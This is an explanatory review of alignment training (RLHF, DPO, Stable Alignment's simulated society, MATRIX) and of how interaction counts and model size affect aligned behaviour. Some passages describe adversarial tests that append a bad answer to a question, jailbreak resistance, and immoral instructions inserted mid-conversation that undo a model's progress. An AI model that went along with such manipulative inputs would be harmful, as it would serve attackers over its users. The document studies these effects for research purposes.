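# How many interactions a language model needs to behave properly, and how alignment training and model size change that

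## What counts as an interaction, as aligned behaviour and as model size

A large language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text before it. A program that only does this is a poor assistant. It may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore add alignment training, which makes a model's behaviour fit what people want. This training requires feedback, which takes time and money to collect, so it matters how much a model needs.

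*Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports, from a 2023 experiment, that alignment training mainly lets a model behave well after fewer interactions, and that increasing model size from 6.8 billion to 175 billion parameters brought no significant improvement. Testing these claims requires fixed definitions of "interaction", "aligned" and "size".

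### Rounds and labels

A round is one exchange in which the model answers, gets a reaction and may answer again. Suppose a tenant asks a model for a letter to the landlord. The first draft is rude, the second is four pages long and the third leaves out the broken boiler. The tenant corrects each draft and the fourth is acceptable, so the letter took three rounds. It improved because the model takes the whole conversation, including the corrections, as its input each time it answers. The model itself has not changed, so the next tenant who asks for this letter will also get a rude first draft.

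Suppose a laboratory pays people to read pairs of answers and mark the better one, and collects 20,000 of these comparisons, known as preference labels. The laboratory uses the labels to change the model, and this affects every later conversation with every user.

Rounds require patience from the user and labels cost the developer money, and the number of one can rise while the other falls. According to the 2023 claim, the developer pays for feedback once, in training, and users then need fewer rounds. Liu and colleagues used interactions in both senses. Their simulated agents revised their answers over successive rounds of feedback, and the researchers then turned the records into 169,000 training samples.

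### What a model goes through, in order

Model size means the number of parameters in a model. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts to bring the model's outputs closer to some target. A comparison of sizes isolates the effect of size only if the researchers hold everything else constant. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the same network design at 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Their paper introduced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions, and described the full sequence of training stages.

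In pretraining, the first stage, developers run a model with random parameters over trillions of words and word fragments, and adjust it to give more probability to whichever one came next. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that this procedure reinforces every fragment equally, whatever its quality. The result is a base model, whose training does not favour answers people like over answers they dislike.

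Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same training calculation as pretraining but on different text. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and training makes the model more likely to produce those answers. Ouyang and colleagues trained on about 13,000 prompts, going over them 16 times. By the usual measure, the model was overfitting after the first pass, but later passes kept improving the ratings people gave it. A prompt with its answer counts as one example, however many times training repeats it.

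Preference labels are judgements of which answer is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observe in *Direct Preference Optimization* that these are often easier to collect than well-written answers. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labelers to rank between four and nine answers to a prompt. Ranking four answers produces 6 pairwise comparisons and ranking nine produces 36, so their 33,000 prompts could yield anything from about 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. Comparisons from the same prompt are far from independent. When the team shuffled all the comparisons together as if they were, the model they trained on them overfitted within a single pass, so they switched to treating all the comparisons from one prompt as a unit. A large number of preference labels may therefore come from far fewer human decisions. It may also involve no human decisions, because the field has shifted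 from human labelers towards language models that do the judging, according to Song (2026) in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*.

A reward model turns these labels into a score, called the reward, for any answer to any prompt. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an old formula for contests between two parties. If answer A has reward rA and answer B has reward rB, then

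P(A preferred to B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB)).

If rA = 1 and rB = 0, the probability is 2.718 / 3.718, or about 73%, since exp(1) is about 2.718 and exp(0) is 1. Rewards of 6 and 5 also give 73%, because only the gap between them matters. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training starts from the choices people actually made and searches for the rewards that make those choices as probable as possible. With a gap of 1, the training loss (the negative logarithm of the label's probability) is 0.31 for a label that agrees with the gap and 1.31 for one that contradicts it, so the contradicting label changes the parameters more.

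In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model then replaces the labelers. The language model in training, called the policy, writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty grows as the policy drifts from the SFT model, because the reward model's scores are no longer reliable once the policy has drifted far. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts without any human labels. Scoring requires only computation, so the number of labels used to train the reward model remains the right measure of how much human feedback the method needs. Any statement of model size must also make clear which model it refers to, because the method uses more than one. Ouyang and colleagues used only 6-billion-parameter reward models, even for the 175-billion-parameter policy, partly because training larger ones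 could be unstable.

RLHF in its usual form keeps four models in memory at once, as Wang and colleagues note. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to drop the separate reward model, which they call direct preference optimization (DPO). They start from a known result. If one maximises reward with a drift penalty of strength β, the best possible policy gives each answer the probability

new(answer) = ref(answer) × exp(reward / β) / Z,

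where "ref" is the probability under the starting model and Z is a number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

reward = β × log(new(answer) / ref(answer)) + β × log Z.

Z is infeasible to compute because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for A and B. It therefore cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the difference between their rewards. This leaves a preference probability written entirely in terms of the policy, so one can train the policy directly on the labels.

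For example, suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other, with β at 0.5. The implied reward gap is 0.5 × (log 2 − log 0.5), or about 0.69, and the formula gives a preference probability of 67%. If labelers choose the preferred answer more than 67% of the time, training pushes the two probabilities further apart. DPO needs less machinery while using the same kind of preference labels, but it may or may not learn more from each label.

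Wang and colleagues describe a newer training stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests. This stage is meant to improve reasoning and uses no preference labels, so it doesn't add to the count of interactions.

### How researchers score aligned behaviour

Ouyang and colleagues count a model as aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless, but they acknowledge that they could measure little of this. They measured whether a model's statements were true instead of whether it was honest, because nobody can directly observe what a model believes. They dropped a general question about potential harm because it required labelers to guess how outputs would be used, and asked about specifics such as violent content instead. They also told labelers to prioritize helpfulness for the training data,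 but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Two studies can therefore use "aligned" to refer to different sets of measurements.

Ratings are the simplest of these measurements. Ouyang and colleagues had people rate answers from 1 to 7. Liu and colleagues had a language model give ratings on a seven-point scale in their simulation, and had people give scores from 1 to 10 in some of their later tests. Rating scales have a maximum, and good models' scores bunch up near it. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, scored models out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with one follow-up each. GPT-3.5 got 7.94 and its successor GPT-4 got 8.99, a gain of 1.05 points. No later model can improve on GPT-4 by that much on this scale, however much better it is, because only 1.01 points are left.

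A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answers to another's. It depends on the opponent. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of cases, but in only 71% when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. Win rates also rise more slowly as a model pulls further ahead. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a model that pulls ahead of a fixed opponent in equal steps of one unit of reward goes from a 50% win rate to 73%, then 88%, then 95%. On a chart, these equal improvements look like diminishing returns.

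Disagreement among people sets an even lower ceiling. The labelers who produced training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another 73% of the time, and those in a second group agreed 77% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they had learned from with 72% accuracy, and those of unfamiliar labelers with 70%. These models may not have learned all there was to learn, because the ceiling on their accuracy is higher than the agreement rate, though well below 100%. If every comparison split the labelers in the same proportion, 73% agreement would mean a split of 84 to 16, and a predictor that always sided with the majority would be right 84% of the time. Song notes more generally that poor agreement between raters, as on complex reasoning or coding tasks, limits what a model can learn from their labels.

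Much of the later evidence replaces human judges with a strong language model, which either picks the better of two answers or grades a single one. Zheng and colleagues tested how far one can trust this. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of comparisons, against 81% between the experts themselves; with ties included the figures fall to 66% and 63%. Two weaknesses bear on everything that uses such judges:

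- **Order.** Given two near-identical answers, GPT-4 kept to its verdict in only 65% of cases when the researchers swapped their order. The remedy is to ask twice and count a win only if both verdicts agree.
- **Length.** The researchers padded 23 answers by repeating a list in other words. GPT-4 preferred the padded version in about 9% of cases, while GPT-3.5 and an early Claude did so in 91%. If alignment training makes answers longer, a weak judge may credit it with more than it achieved.

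A more serious problem for claims about plateaus is that GPT-4's agreement with people fell from nearly 100% for pairs of models far apart in quality to about 70% for pairs close together. The judge is therefore least reliable for deciding whether a larger model is still slightly better. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of work on long conversations, cites evidence that a judge's reliability can also drift from round to round when the user keeps trying to provoke bad answers.

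Multiple-choice tests don't need a judge. The researcher offers a true and a false statement, or a moral and an immoral action, and counts how often the model favours the right one. Guessing between two options already earns 50%, which leaves a narrow range for real differences. Such tests may also measure the wrong thing. Zheng and colleagues compared LLaMA-13B, a base model, with Alpaca-13B, the same model after fine-tuning on instructions. The two scored almost the same on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge (47.0% and 48.1%), but on MT-Bench the score rose from 2.61 to 4.53 out of 10 after fine-tuning.

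Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the apparent ceiling. They found saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks they examined. They use the term stagnation when the scores are indistinguishable but well below the ceiling, which may be due to the models, noise or a test too insensitive to tell the models apart. On a test of 200 questions, for example, the difference between scores of 90% and 88% could easily be chance; by the ordinary standard-error formula, the gap would have to exceed about 6 points to be statistically significant. So a flat curve between a small model and a large one may reflect scores near the ceiling or too few test items, and doesn't by itself show that size has stopped mattering.

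### Three questions

The 2023 claim treats three questions as one, though they need different experiments. The first is whether alignment training reduces the number of rounds a user needs before a model behaves well. Testing this requires scoring the same model after each round, with and without the training. The second is how many examples or preference labels the training itself needs, and at what point more of them stop helping. Testing this requires varying the amount of feedback while keeping the model fixed. The third is how each of these numbers depends on parameter count. This has to be answered separately for rounds and for labels, because a model of 175 billion parameters might learn good behaviour from a tenth of the labels that a small model needs, while its users might still have to correct it just as often.

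## The simulated society experiment of 2023

The claims about rounds and size come from the simulation Liu and colleagues ran, not from the small model they then trained on its records. They repeated the training on larger models, so that experiment is also relevant to size.

### A hundred copies of one model

The simulation, called SANDBOX, is a grid of 10 by 10 cells with one agent in each. An agent is a language model together with a store of the questions it has met and the answers it gave. All 100 agents of a society run on the same model, so only their positions and their stores tell them apart. In each round an agent receives a question that invites a bad answer, for example how to steal from a cash register without getting caught. It then goes through a procedure that Liu and colleagues call Back-Scatter:

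1. The program searches the agent's store for the most similar earlier question. If the match is close enough, the old answer goes into the prompt, and the agent drafts a new answer in line with it.
2. The agent sends the question and the draft to a selection of other agents, nearby or further off.
3. Each of them rates the draft from 1 to 7 for alignment (is it harmless, unbiased, honest and helpful?) and from 1 to 7 for engagement (would one like to go on talking to its author?), and gives reasons.
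4. The agent revises its draft in the light of this feedback, and the revised answer goes into its store.

Separate observer agents, which have no memory store, rate the draft and the revision on the same two scales. These agents run on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model that powered ChatGPT at the time, and the simulation's results are their average ratings.

The agents' parameters never change, so the simulation measures interactions during use rather than training. An agent improves within a round because it receives criticism, and across rounds because its store accumulates revised answers. The second kind of improvement was absent in the case of the tenant and the rude letter, where the corrections were lost when the conversation ended. Liu and colleagues expect that agents could not build on earlier rounds without the store. Their count of interactions therefore measures experience gathered over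 many different questions, not how many times one person has to correct one answer. A chatbot that keeps nothing from one user to the next would not benefit from most of that experience.

A society stops when the product of its alignment and engagement ratings no longer rises. The paper calls this state Pareto optimality, which in economics means that one quantity can't be raised without lowering another. The product rule is stricter because it also determines how much of one rating can be traded for the other. An answer rated 6 for alignment and 3 for engagement scores 18, while one rated 5 and 4 scores 20, so a society can stop at a less aligned point because its answers there are more pleasant to read. A flat refusal may be harmless but scores poorly under this rule.

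### Size and rounds in the simulation

The main figure has five panels, a to e. Each shows a society's average ratings as interactions accumulate, with a star marking where the society began. The models include members of OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 series. Of the models shown, only the one in panel e had alignment training.

Liu and colleagues report that larger models generally reached a better final state. But GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters did not do significantly better than the 6.8-billion version, which is almost 26 times smaller (they write "20-fold"). They conclude that scaling alone does not guarantee better alignment and that small models can be good enough. They also conclude, by comparing panel e with the other panels, that alignment training mainly lets a model reach higher alignment in fewer interactions, which matters because users expect a proper answer at once.

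In the July 2023 preprint, Liu and colleagues made a stronger claim about size, writing in the figure's caption that the gain from scaling "appears to plateau beyond a certain size". The caption in the version published in 2024 lacks that sentence, but the main text's comparison of 6.8 and 175 billion parameters is unchanged. The published wording is easier to defend, because a comparison of two sizes can't show a plateau. Both captions include the remark that larger models generally did better. This fits with the flat results from 6.8 to 175 billion parameters only if the gains came below 6.8 billion, or from models that differed in more than size.

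The paper also gives no statistical test for this comparison, so it is unclear what "significant" means. A bigger problem is that when the researchers replaced the 6.8-billion-parameter model with the 175-billion one, they changed both the agent that writes the answer and all the agents that criticise it. A society's rating therefore depends on how well a model answers, how well it criticises and how well it uses criticism. GPT-3 without alignment training may have been a poor critic at both sizes, in which case the larger model received little useful feedback. The larger model might still improve faster with a human user who explains clearly what is wrong. The simulation can't settle this because no society mixed model sizes.

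The finding about rounds has a similar gap, because a model may need fewer rounds only because its first answer was better. Suppose two models each gain half a point of alignment per round, one starting from a rating of 3 and the other from 5. The first needs five rounds to reach 5.5 and the second needs one, though both respond equally well to feedback. Alignment training that only improved the first answer would produce this pattern. The user is served equally well either way, but only a model that makes better use of feedback can be expected to recover quickly when a conversation has gone wrong. The starting point may also depend on the settings. The example command in *Stable Alignment*, the public code for the experiment, starts a small society with an option named "all_bad". If the published runs began from deliberately bad answers, as the name suggests, the number of rounds partly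 measures how quickly a model moves away from them.

Only one panel shows an aligned model, too. OpenAI's models of those years differed in their pretraining text and in other ways besides alignment training, so panel e does not isolate the effect of that training. A cleaner test would have run the simulation with the same model before and after alignment training. Liu and colleagues had a suitable pair, since they later trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves, but they report no such run.

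Finally, the judge was a language model that had itself received alignment training from OpenAI. It may well prefer answers in the style of models with similar training, which would raise the starting point in panel e. *SOTOPIA-π*, a study that trained language agents for social interaction, found that model judges overestimated the abilities of specifically the agents that had received this training. The direction of the finding about rounds is still plausible, but its size is unknown because the figure doesn't show how much of the lead comes from the training, the judge or the starting point.

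### Training a small model on the records

In the second part of the work, Liu and colleagues ran three societies, one each on OpenAI's text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4. The first two models have 175 billion parameters each, and OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-4. The 9,662 questions came from a dataset Anthropic had published for RLHF. Each question yielded a draft, several criticisms with ratings, and a revision.

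The team built 169,000 training samples from these records, or about 17 per question, according to the main text. The appendix gives 42,000 samples for a first release and 93,800 for a second, while SourcePulse's *Stable-Alignment by agi-templar*, a third-party summary of the code, lists data files of 93,800 and 169,000. The amount of feedback behind the result is therefore uncertain by a factor of four. No person wrote or labelled any of the samples, but the observers that rated the answers were models that OpenAI had trained with RLHF, so human labels influenced the ratings indirectly.

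The training method, Stable Alignment, has three stages:

- **Imitation.** The model learns to give a highly rated answer to a question.
- **Self-critic.** The model gets a question with an answer, good or bad, and learns to write the feedback on it.
- **Realignment.** The model gets a question with a bad answer attached, and learns to write the feedback and then a better answer.

The self-critic stage is ordinary SFT. The other two use a loss that Liu and colleagues call contrastive preference optimization (CPO). Training takes four answers to the same question at a time. If r is an answer's rating and J its SFT loss, which is low when the model finds the answer probable, then

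penalty = sum over the lower-rated answers i of max(J_best − J_i + (r_best − r_i) × M, 0)

total loss = J_best + λ × penalty.

M is a constant, and λ is the weight of the penalty, which the team set at 0.2. The first term makes the best answer more probable. The penalty is zero once every other answer is less probable than the best one by a margin that grows with the difference in rating.

Take M as 0.1 for illustration, and a best answer with a rating of 6 and a loss of 1.2. An answer with a rating of 5 and a loss of 1.25 adds 1.2 − 1.25 + 0.1 = 0.05 to the penalty. One with a rating of 3 and a loss of 1.6 would add −0.1, which the formula turns into zero: the model already finds it improbable enough. One with a rating of 2 and a loss of 1.3 adds 0.3, because the model still finds a very bad answer nearly as probable as the best. The penalty is 0.35 and the total loss is 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.35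 = 1.27. DPO, by contrast, takes from each label only which answer won. (The paper's pseudocode differs slightly from its formula. It averages the three terms before it cuts off negative values, so the −0.1 would offset part of the 0.3.)

The team started from Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA 7B already trained to follow instructions on 52,000 examples written by GPT-3, and trained it for about ten hours on eight graphics processors. They then asked people to rate, from 1 to 10, its answers to 200 new questions from the Anthropic collection used in the simulation. An adversarial version of the test adds a bad answer after each question, which could lead the model to continue in the same way. TruthfulQA is a multiple-choice test on which models often pick a common misconception.

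| Model | Ordinary questions | Adversarial version | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 4.34 | 3.28 | 0.28 |
| Alpaca | 5.49 | 2.52 | 0.30 |
| Alpaca with SFT on good answers | 6.31 | 3.49 | 0.34 |
| TRLX (open-source RLHF) | 5.69 | 5.22 | 0.31 |
| DPO | 6.54 | 5.83 | 0.36 |
| Imitation stage only | 6.43 | 6.27 | 0.40 |
| Imitation and self-critic | 6.56 | 6.59 | 0.47 |
| All three stages | 7.35 | 8.23 | 0.53 |
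| ChatGPT, for reference | 7.72 | 8.43 | 0.60 |

Training the model to follow instructions lowered its score on adversarial questions from 3.28 to 2.52. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca completes whatever it is asked to. On ordinary questions, the new loss did no better than DPO. The model scored 6.43 after the imitation stage alone, compared with 6.54 for DPO on data from the same simulation. Nearly all of the advantage came from realignment, which added 0.79 points on ordinary questions and 1.64 on adversarial ones. Realignment trains the model on questions with a bad answer attached, which is also the format of the adversarial test. The adversarial score of 8.23 therefore shows that a 7-billion-parameter model can learn to resist a form of attack it was trained on, but it is weaker evidence about other kinds of attack. The gain on TruthfulQA is more convincing in this respect because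 the simulation did not cover its topics.

The ablations, in which researchers leave out one component at a time, gave inconsistent results. In the preprint, with GPT-4 as the judge, Liu and colleagues found that leaving out a preliminary round of SFT cut the score on ordinary questions from 7.73 to 6.15, and they called that round necessary. In the published version, the score was 7.35 with or without it. The preprint also gives what seems to be the same complete method two different scores on the same test, 7.17 in the main results and 7.73 in the ablations, so differences of half a point between variants should carry little weight. The much larger gap between the untrained LLaMA and the fully trained model appears in both versions, with both GPT-4 and human raters.

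### Small models catching up, or a common ceiling

Liu and colleagues repeated the training on LLaMA-2 7B and two of Google's PaLM 2 models, Bison and the larger Unicorn. These are the ratings on ordinary questions, with the LLaMA models trained directly from the base model.

| Model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 4.34 | 7.30 | 2.96 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 4.59 | 7.38 | 2.79 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 6.21 | 7.49 | 1.28 |
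| PaLM 2 Unicorn | 7.33 | 7.55 | 0.22 |

The best and worst models were 2.99 points apart before training and 0.25 points apart afterwards. Scores also converged on the adversarial test, where LLaMA 7B rose from 3.28 to 8.25 and Unicorn only from 8.31 to 8.44. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a greater improvement for smaller models, which describes the results correctly but does not explain why the larger models gained so little.

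Unicorn gained only 0.22 points, partly because it had little room to improve. The scale goes up to 10, but ChatGPT got only 7.72 from the same kind of raters, which suggests that they rarely gave a good answer much more than that. Unicorn reached 7.55 after training. Measured against ChatGPT's score, LLaMA 7B closed 88% of its gap, Bison 85% and Unicorn 56%, so by this measure the small model and the middle one improved almost equally. Any training that pulls models towards a common level will produce the largest gains for the model that starts lowest. Unicorn's gain may even be due to chance. The paper's scores for Unicorn have a spread of 1.3 before training and 1.2 after, and if these are standard deviations over 200 questions, a difference would have to exceed roughly 0.25 to be statistically significant.

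The common level could also come from the teachers, since a model that imitates recorded answers has no obvious way to surpass them. One ablation is evidence against the simplest form of this idea. Using only agents that OpenAI had not trained with a reward model, such as text-davinci-002, lowered the 7B model's score only from 7.35 to 7.31. If the quality of the teachers' own answers set the limit, removing the better teachers should have lowered the score more. The observer, gpt-3.5-turbo, stayed the same, so the limit may come from how it judged answers, which determined what the small model learned to imitate. A second ablation used records from a single agent with no peers to correct it. The score on ordinary questions fell slightly, to 7.22, but the score on a test with toxic prompts fell from 13.7 to 11.5, most of the way back to the 10.6 of the model without Stable Alignment. Peer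 criticism therefore helped, mainly in the harder cases.

The trained LLaMA 7B really did catch up with ChatGPT in some respects. In a separate survey, 206 Americans rated its harmlessness at 5.52 out of 7, close to ChatGPT's 5.69 and well above the 4.25 of the version trained with SFT alone. They also found it more engaging than ChatGPT, at 4.68 against 4.15. In direct comparisons, people judged it at least as good as ChatGPT 66% of the time, ties included. It did not catch up in knowledge. Its MMLU score went from 33.7% to 34.2%, on a test where guessing yields 25%, so a model can evidently learn to decline a request politely and explain why without knowing much.

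Both explanations hold. The 7B model reached the level of much larger ones on these tests, and the larger models' scores were too close to the maximum to show whether they could have improved further. It is harder to say how the gains relate to the number of parameters, because Google has not disclosed the sizes of Bison and Unicorn. Unicorn may also have had alignment training already, since it scored 8.31 on the adversarial test before Stable Alignment. Both models come from a different company than LLaMA and were pretrained differently. Comparing Bison with Unicorn would isolate size, but that gives only two data points, one of them near the maximum score.

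### A simulation in which the critic's size varies

A later study, *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation* (Pang, Tang and colleagues, 2024), separates the size of the model that answers from the size of the model that supplies the criticism, which were inseparable in SANDBOX. It introduces MATRIX, a simulator in which one model plays all the parts in a short scene. The model answers the user's question, then invents the people and objects that the answer would affect, up to four roles in all, and acts out what happens if somebody follows the advice. A moderator, played by the same model, rejects impossible actions, decides who notices what, and records the harm done. At the end the model reads a summary, criticises its first answer and revises it. Each accepted action in the scene counts as one interaction. There are at most 12, and the user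 sees none of them.

One experiment tested all nine combinations of a model that wrote the first answer and a model that ran the simulation, each with 7, 13 or 30 billion parameters. For each combination, GPT-4 compared the final answers to 100 questions with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo. Averaged over the answering models, the win rate was 46% with the 7-billion-parameter simulator, 45% with the 13-billion one and 64% with the 30-billion one. The size of the answering model made little difference, with win rates of 49%, 52% and 53% from smallest to largest, averaged over the simulators.

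Pang and colleagues conclude that results improve as the simulating model grows, but their data show no improvement from 7 to 13 billion parameters and a clear one from 13 to 30 billion. With only 100 questions per combination, the exact shape of the trend is uncertain. Still, the experiment suggests that the quality of the feedback depends more on model size than the quality of the first draft does. It also makes the flat result in SANDBOX harder to generalise. Liu and colleagues found no effect of size between 6.8 and 175 billion parameters in models without alignment training, whereas MATRIX ran on models that had already learned to follow instructions and could play a role when told to. Size may start to help only once a model can do that.

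Pang and colleagues also ran a version of Stable Alignment to compare with their own method, MATRIX. It is the nearest thing to a replication, though not a close one. They used 100 agents and 500 rounds, but the peers and raters were copies of the base model, with no stronger teacher. Because the original training code was unavailable, they replaced the contrastive loss with supervised fine-tuning on the highest-rated answers. On questions from the Anthropic collection, a 30-billion-parameter model trained with MATRIX beat this version in 80% of comparisons and lost 4%. It beat the base model without further training in 84% and lost 6%, so the re-run seems to have improved the base model very little on those questions. The re-run did somewhat better on two other sets of harmful questions. The most likely explanation is that the 2023 gains needed teachers or raters more capable than the model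 in training. But the re-run is poor evidence against the original method, because it tested a weakened version and was done by researchers with a competing method.

MATRIX bears on rounds as well, and here it supports Liu and colleagues. Simulating a scene before every answer is slow. With a model of 7 billion parameters it took 342 seconds per question instead of 3.5. The team therefore trained the models on their own revised answers to 12,000 questions, after which they could answer without any simulation, in about 6 seconds. For the 30-billion model, GPT-4's verdicts against the untrained version on 100 questions, leaving out ties, were as follows:

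- the untrained model with simulation won 92.0%;
- the trained model without simulation won 93.3%;
- the trained model with simulation won 95.6%.

Training improved the model as much as up to a dozen interactions did. Simulation added little after training, though win rates were already so high that there was little room for improvement. This result compares a single model before and after training, which the 2023 figure does not. However, the interactions were internal to the model and involved no corrections from users.

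The larger model did better here too. The trained 13-billion-parameter model won 51% of its comparisons with GPT-3.5-Turbo on the Anthropic questions, and the trained 30-billion-parameter model won 65%. On three sets of harmful questions, the larger model did better than the smaller one by 4, 4 and 11 points. Each model wrote its own training data, so the larger one had better training data as well as more parameters. Human raters still preferred the 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-4 on a set of harmful questions.

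The same study shows that training can reduce the number of interactions a model needs to behave well while making it much worse at using the ones it gets. When Pang and colleagues trained the 30-billion-parameter model only on harmless answers to harmful questions, its first answers won 89.3% of the decided comparisons, but its win rate fell to 21.4% when they let it simulate and revise. Adding ordinary helpful answers to the training data raised the win rate after revision to 63.3%. Revision improved on the first answer only when the data also included records of the simulations.

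## How many rounds of conversation a trained model needs

A trained model may need fewer rounds because its first answer is better or because it uses corrections better. Studies outside simulated societies help separate these explanations, starting with the shortest case, a single request to avoid a fault.

### Asking for an unbiased answer

Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model stops giving biased answers when the prompt asks it to. They call this ability moral self-correction. They trained models of eight sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, with RLHF on the same human feedback. To see the effect of training, they tested each model after 50 steps and then after every hundred steps up to 1,000.

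In one question from BBQ, one of their tests, a grandson and a grandfather are trying to book a cab, and the model has to say which of them was not comfortable using the phone. The text doesn't say, so the right answer is that one can't tell, and a model that picks the grandfather is relying on a stereotype. The researchers posed such questions alone, then with a sentence asking for an unbiased answer, and then with both that sentence and a prompt that made the model first reason about how to avoid bias. In the 175-billion-parameter model after 800 training steps, the request alone cut the bias score by about 43%, and adding the reasoning step brought the total reduction to about 84%.

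Ganguli and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges at 22 billion parameters, but only one of their three tests shows smaller models failing to reduce bias when asked. On BBQ, models below 22 billion parameters had bias scores near zero without any request, so they had almost nothing to correct. In a test where a law professor asks whether to admit a student, models below 52 billion parameters treated Black and white applicants about equally, with or without the request. In the third test, Winogender, the model fills in the missing pronoun in a sentence about, say, a nurse, and the score is how closely its use of "her" follows the share of women in each occupation. Without the request, the correlation was about 0.6 at every size, and the request lowered it only in models of 22 billion parameters or more.

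The admissions test also shows that training and help during use can partly replace each other. With the request alone, the 175-billion-parameter model favoured white students by 15 percentage points after 50 steps of RLHF, treated the two groups equally after about 600, and favoured Black students by 10 points after 1,000. When it also reasoned before answering, it reached equal treatment after about 200 steps. On Winogender, more RLHF had no clear effect.

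Later work, *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024), found moral self-correction in much smaller models. The researchers made similar requests of seven models with 355 million to 70 billion parameters. All the models with at least 3.8 billion parameters gave fairer answers on request, while a 1-billion-parameter model sometimes did worse. Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 beat all three Llama-2 models on BBQ, including the 70-billion-parameter one, both with and without the request. The researchers attribute this to Phi-3's safety training.

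The new threshold of 3.8 billion parameters is no more certain than the old one. The researchers tested nothing between 1 and 3.8 billion parameters, and their three smallest models were base models, so the models differed in training as well as size. Two of the three, versions of GPT-2 from 2019, could not answer in the required format. Still, Phi-3's result makes it unlikely that 22 billion parameters was ever a general requirement. Anthropic's models of 3.5 and 6.4 billion parameters failed on Winogender in 2023, and a model of similar size passed a year later, though it was scored differently, by the share of answers that began with "they", "their" or "them".

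The ability may be little more than following instructions. When the researchers asked for a biased answer instead, the 7- and 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 models became more biased on every test. When the request told the models to use "they", every model with at least 3.8 billion parameters got a perfect score.

These experiments give the request together with the question, so they don't measure how many rounds a model needs. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested this by repeating a general request, such as not to rely on stereotypes, for five or ten rounds with a 7-billion-parameter model trained by SFT alone. The model reached its best score in the first round and stayed there, both on multiple-choice questions about social bias and in resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety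 training. Writing text free of toxic language took more rounds, with the score levelling off within six on average.

Their explanation is that each repetition makes the model less uncertain, until its answers hardly vary. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2024), shows uncertainty falling until about the tenth round, well after the toxicity score had stopped improving, so the later rounds made the wording more uniform without making it less toxic. The progress was also easy to undo. The researchers used a classifier to measure how closely the model's internal activity resembled its activity on toxic text. When they inserted immoral instructions in rounds 2, 5 and 8, the resemblance rose sharply at once, despite the good instructions in between.

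These counts of one and six rounds measure when the answers stopped changing, not necessarily when they became good. Both counts come from a single trained model, with no base model for comparison, so they don't show how many rounds the training saved.

### Problems that take several turns

Repeating a fixed request imitates a conversation poorly, because each turn of a conversation may bring something new. Two studies of such conversations are evidence against a simple version of the 2023 claim that alignment training reduces the number of rounds a model needs.

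*MINT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on problems in reasoning, coding and decision-making, with up to five turns per problem. Between attempts, a model could see the output of code it had written, or read comments from GPT-4 acting as a user. Each turn with tools raised the success rate by 1 to 8 percentage points, and the comments raised it by 2 to 17 points. But instruction tuning (SFT on requests with good answers) and RLHF generally made the models worse at these multi-turn tasks. Models that did better on a single turn also did not always do better over several.

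The MINT problems have right answers, so the study does not directly measure harmlessness or politeness. The models also date from 2023, when most training data consisted of single exchanges.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how models perform when users don't say everything at the start. They split complete task descriptions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them turn by turn. Across six kinds of task, the 15 models scored 39% lower on average than when they got the full description at once. The models kept about 95% of their score when they received all the pieces in a single message, so splitting the text was not the main cause of the drop.

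Large models had no clear advantage. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and the strongest commercial models of the time all lost roughly 30 to 40%. Their best runs were only somewhat worse than before, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled. The models tended to guess the missing details, write a full solution too early and then stick to it. Each further round brings new information, but the model also rereads its own wrong guess. In the case of the tenant's letter, a model might assume that the complaint is about the rent and write two pages. When the tenant mentions the boiler, the model adds a paragraph about it but leaves the rest of the letter about rent.

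All 15 models had already received alignment training, so the study doesn't show whether the training caused the problem. But the usual kind of training had not solved it by 2025 at any model size tested.

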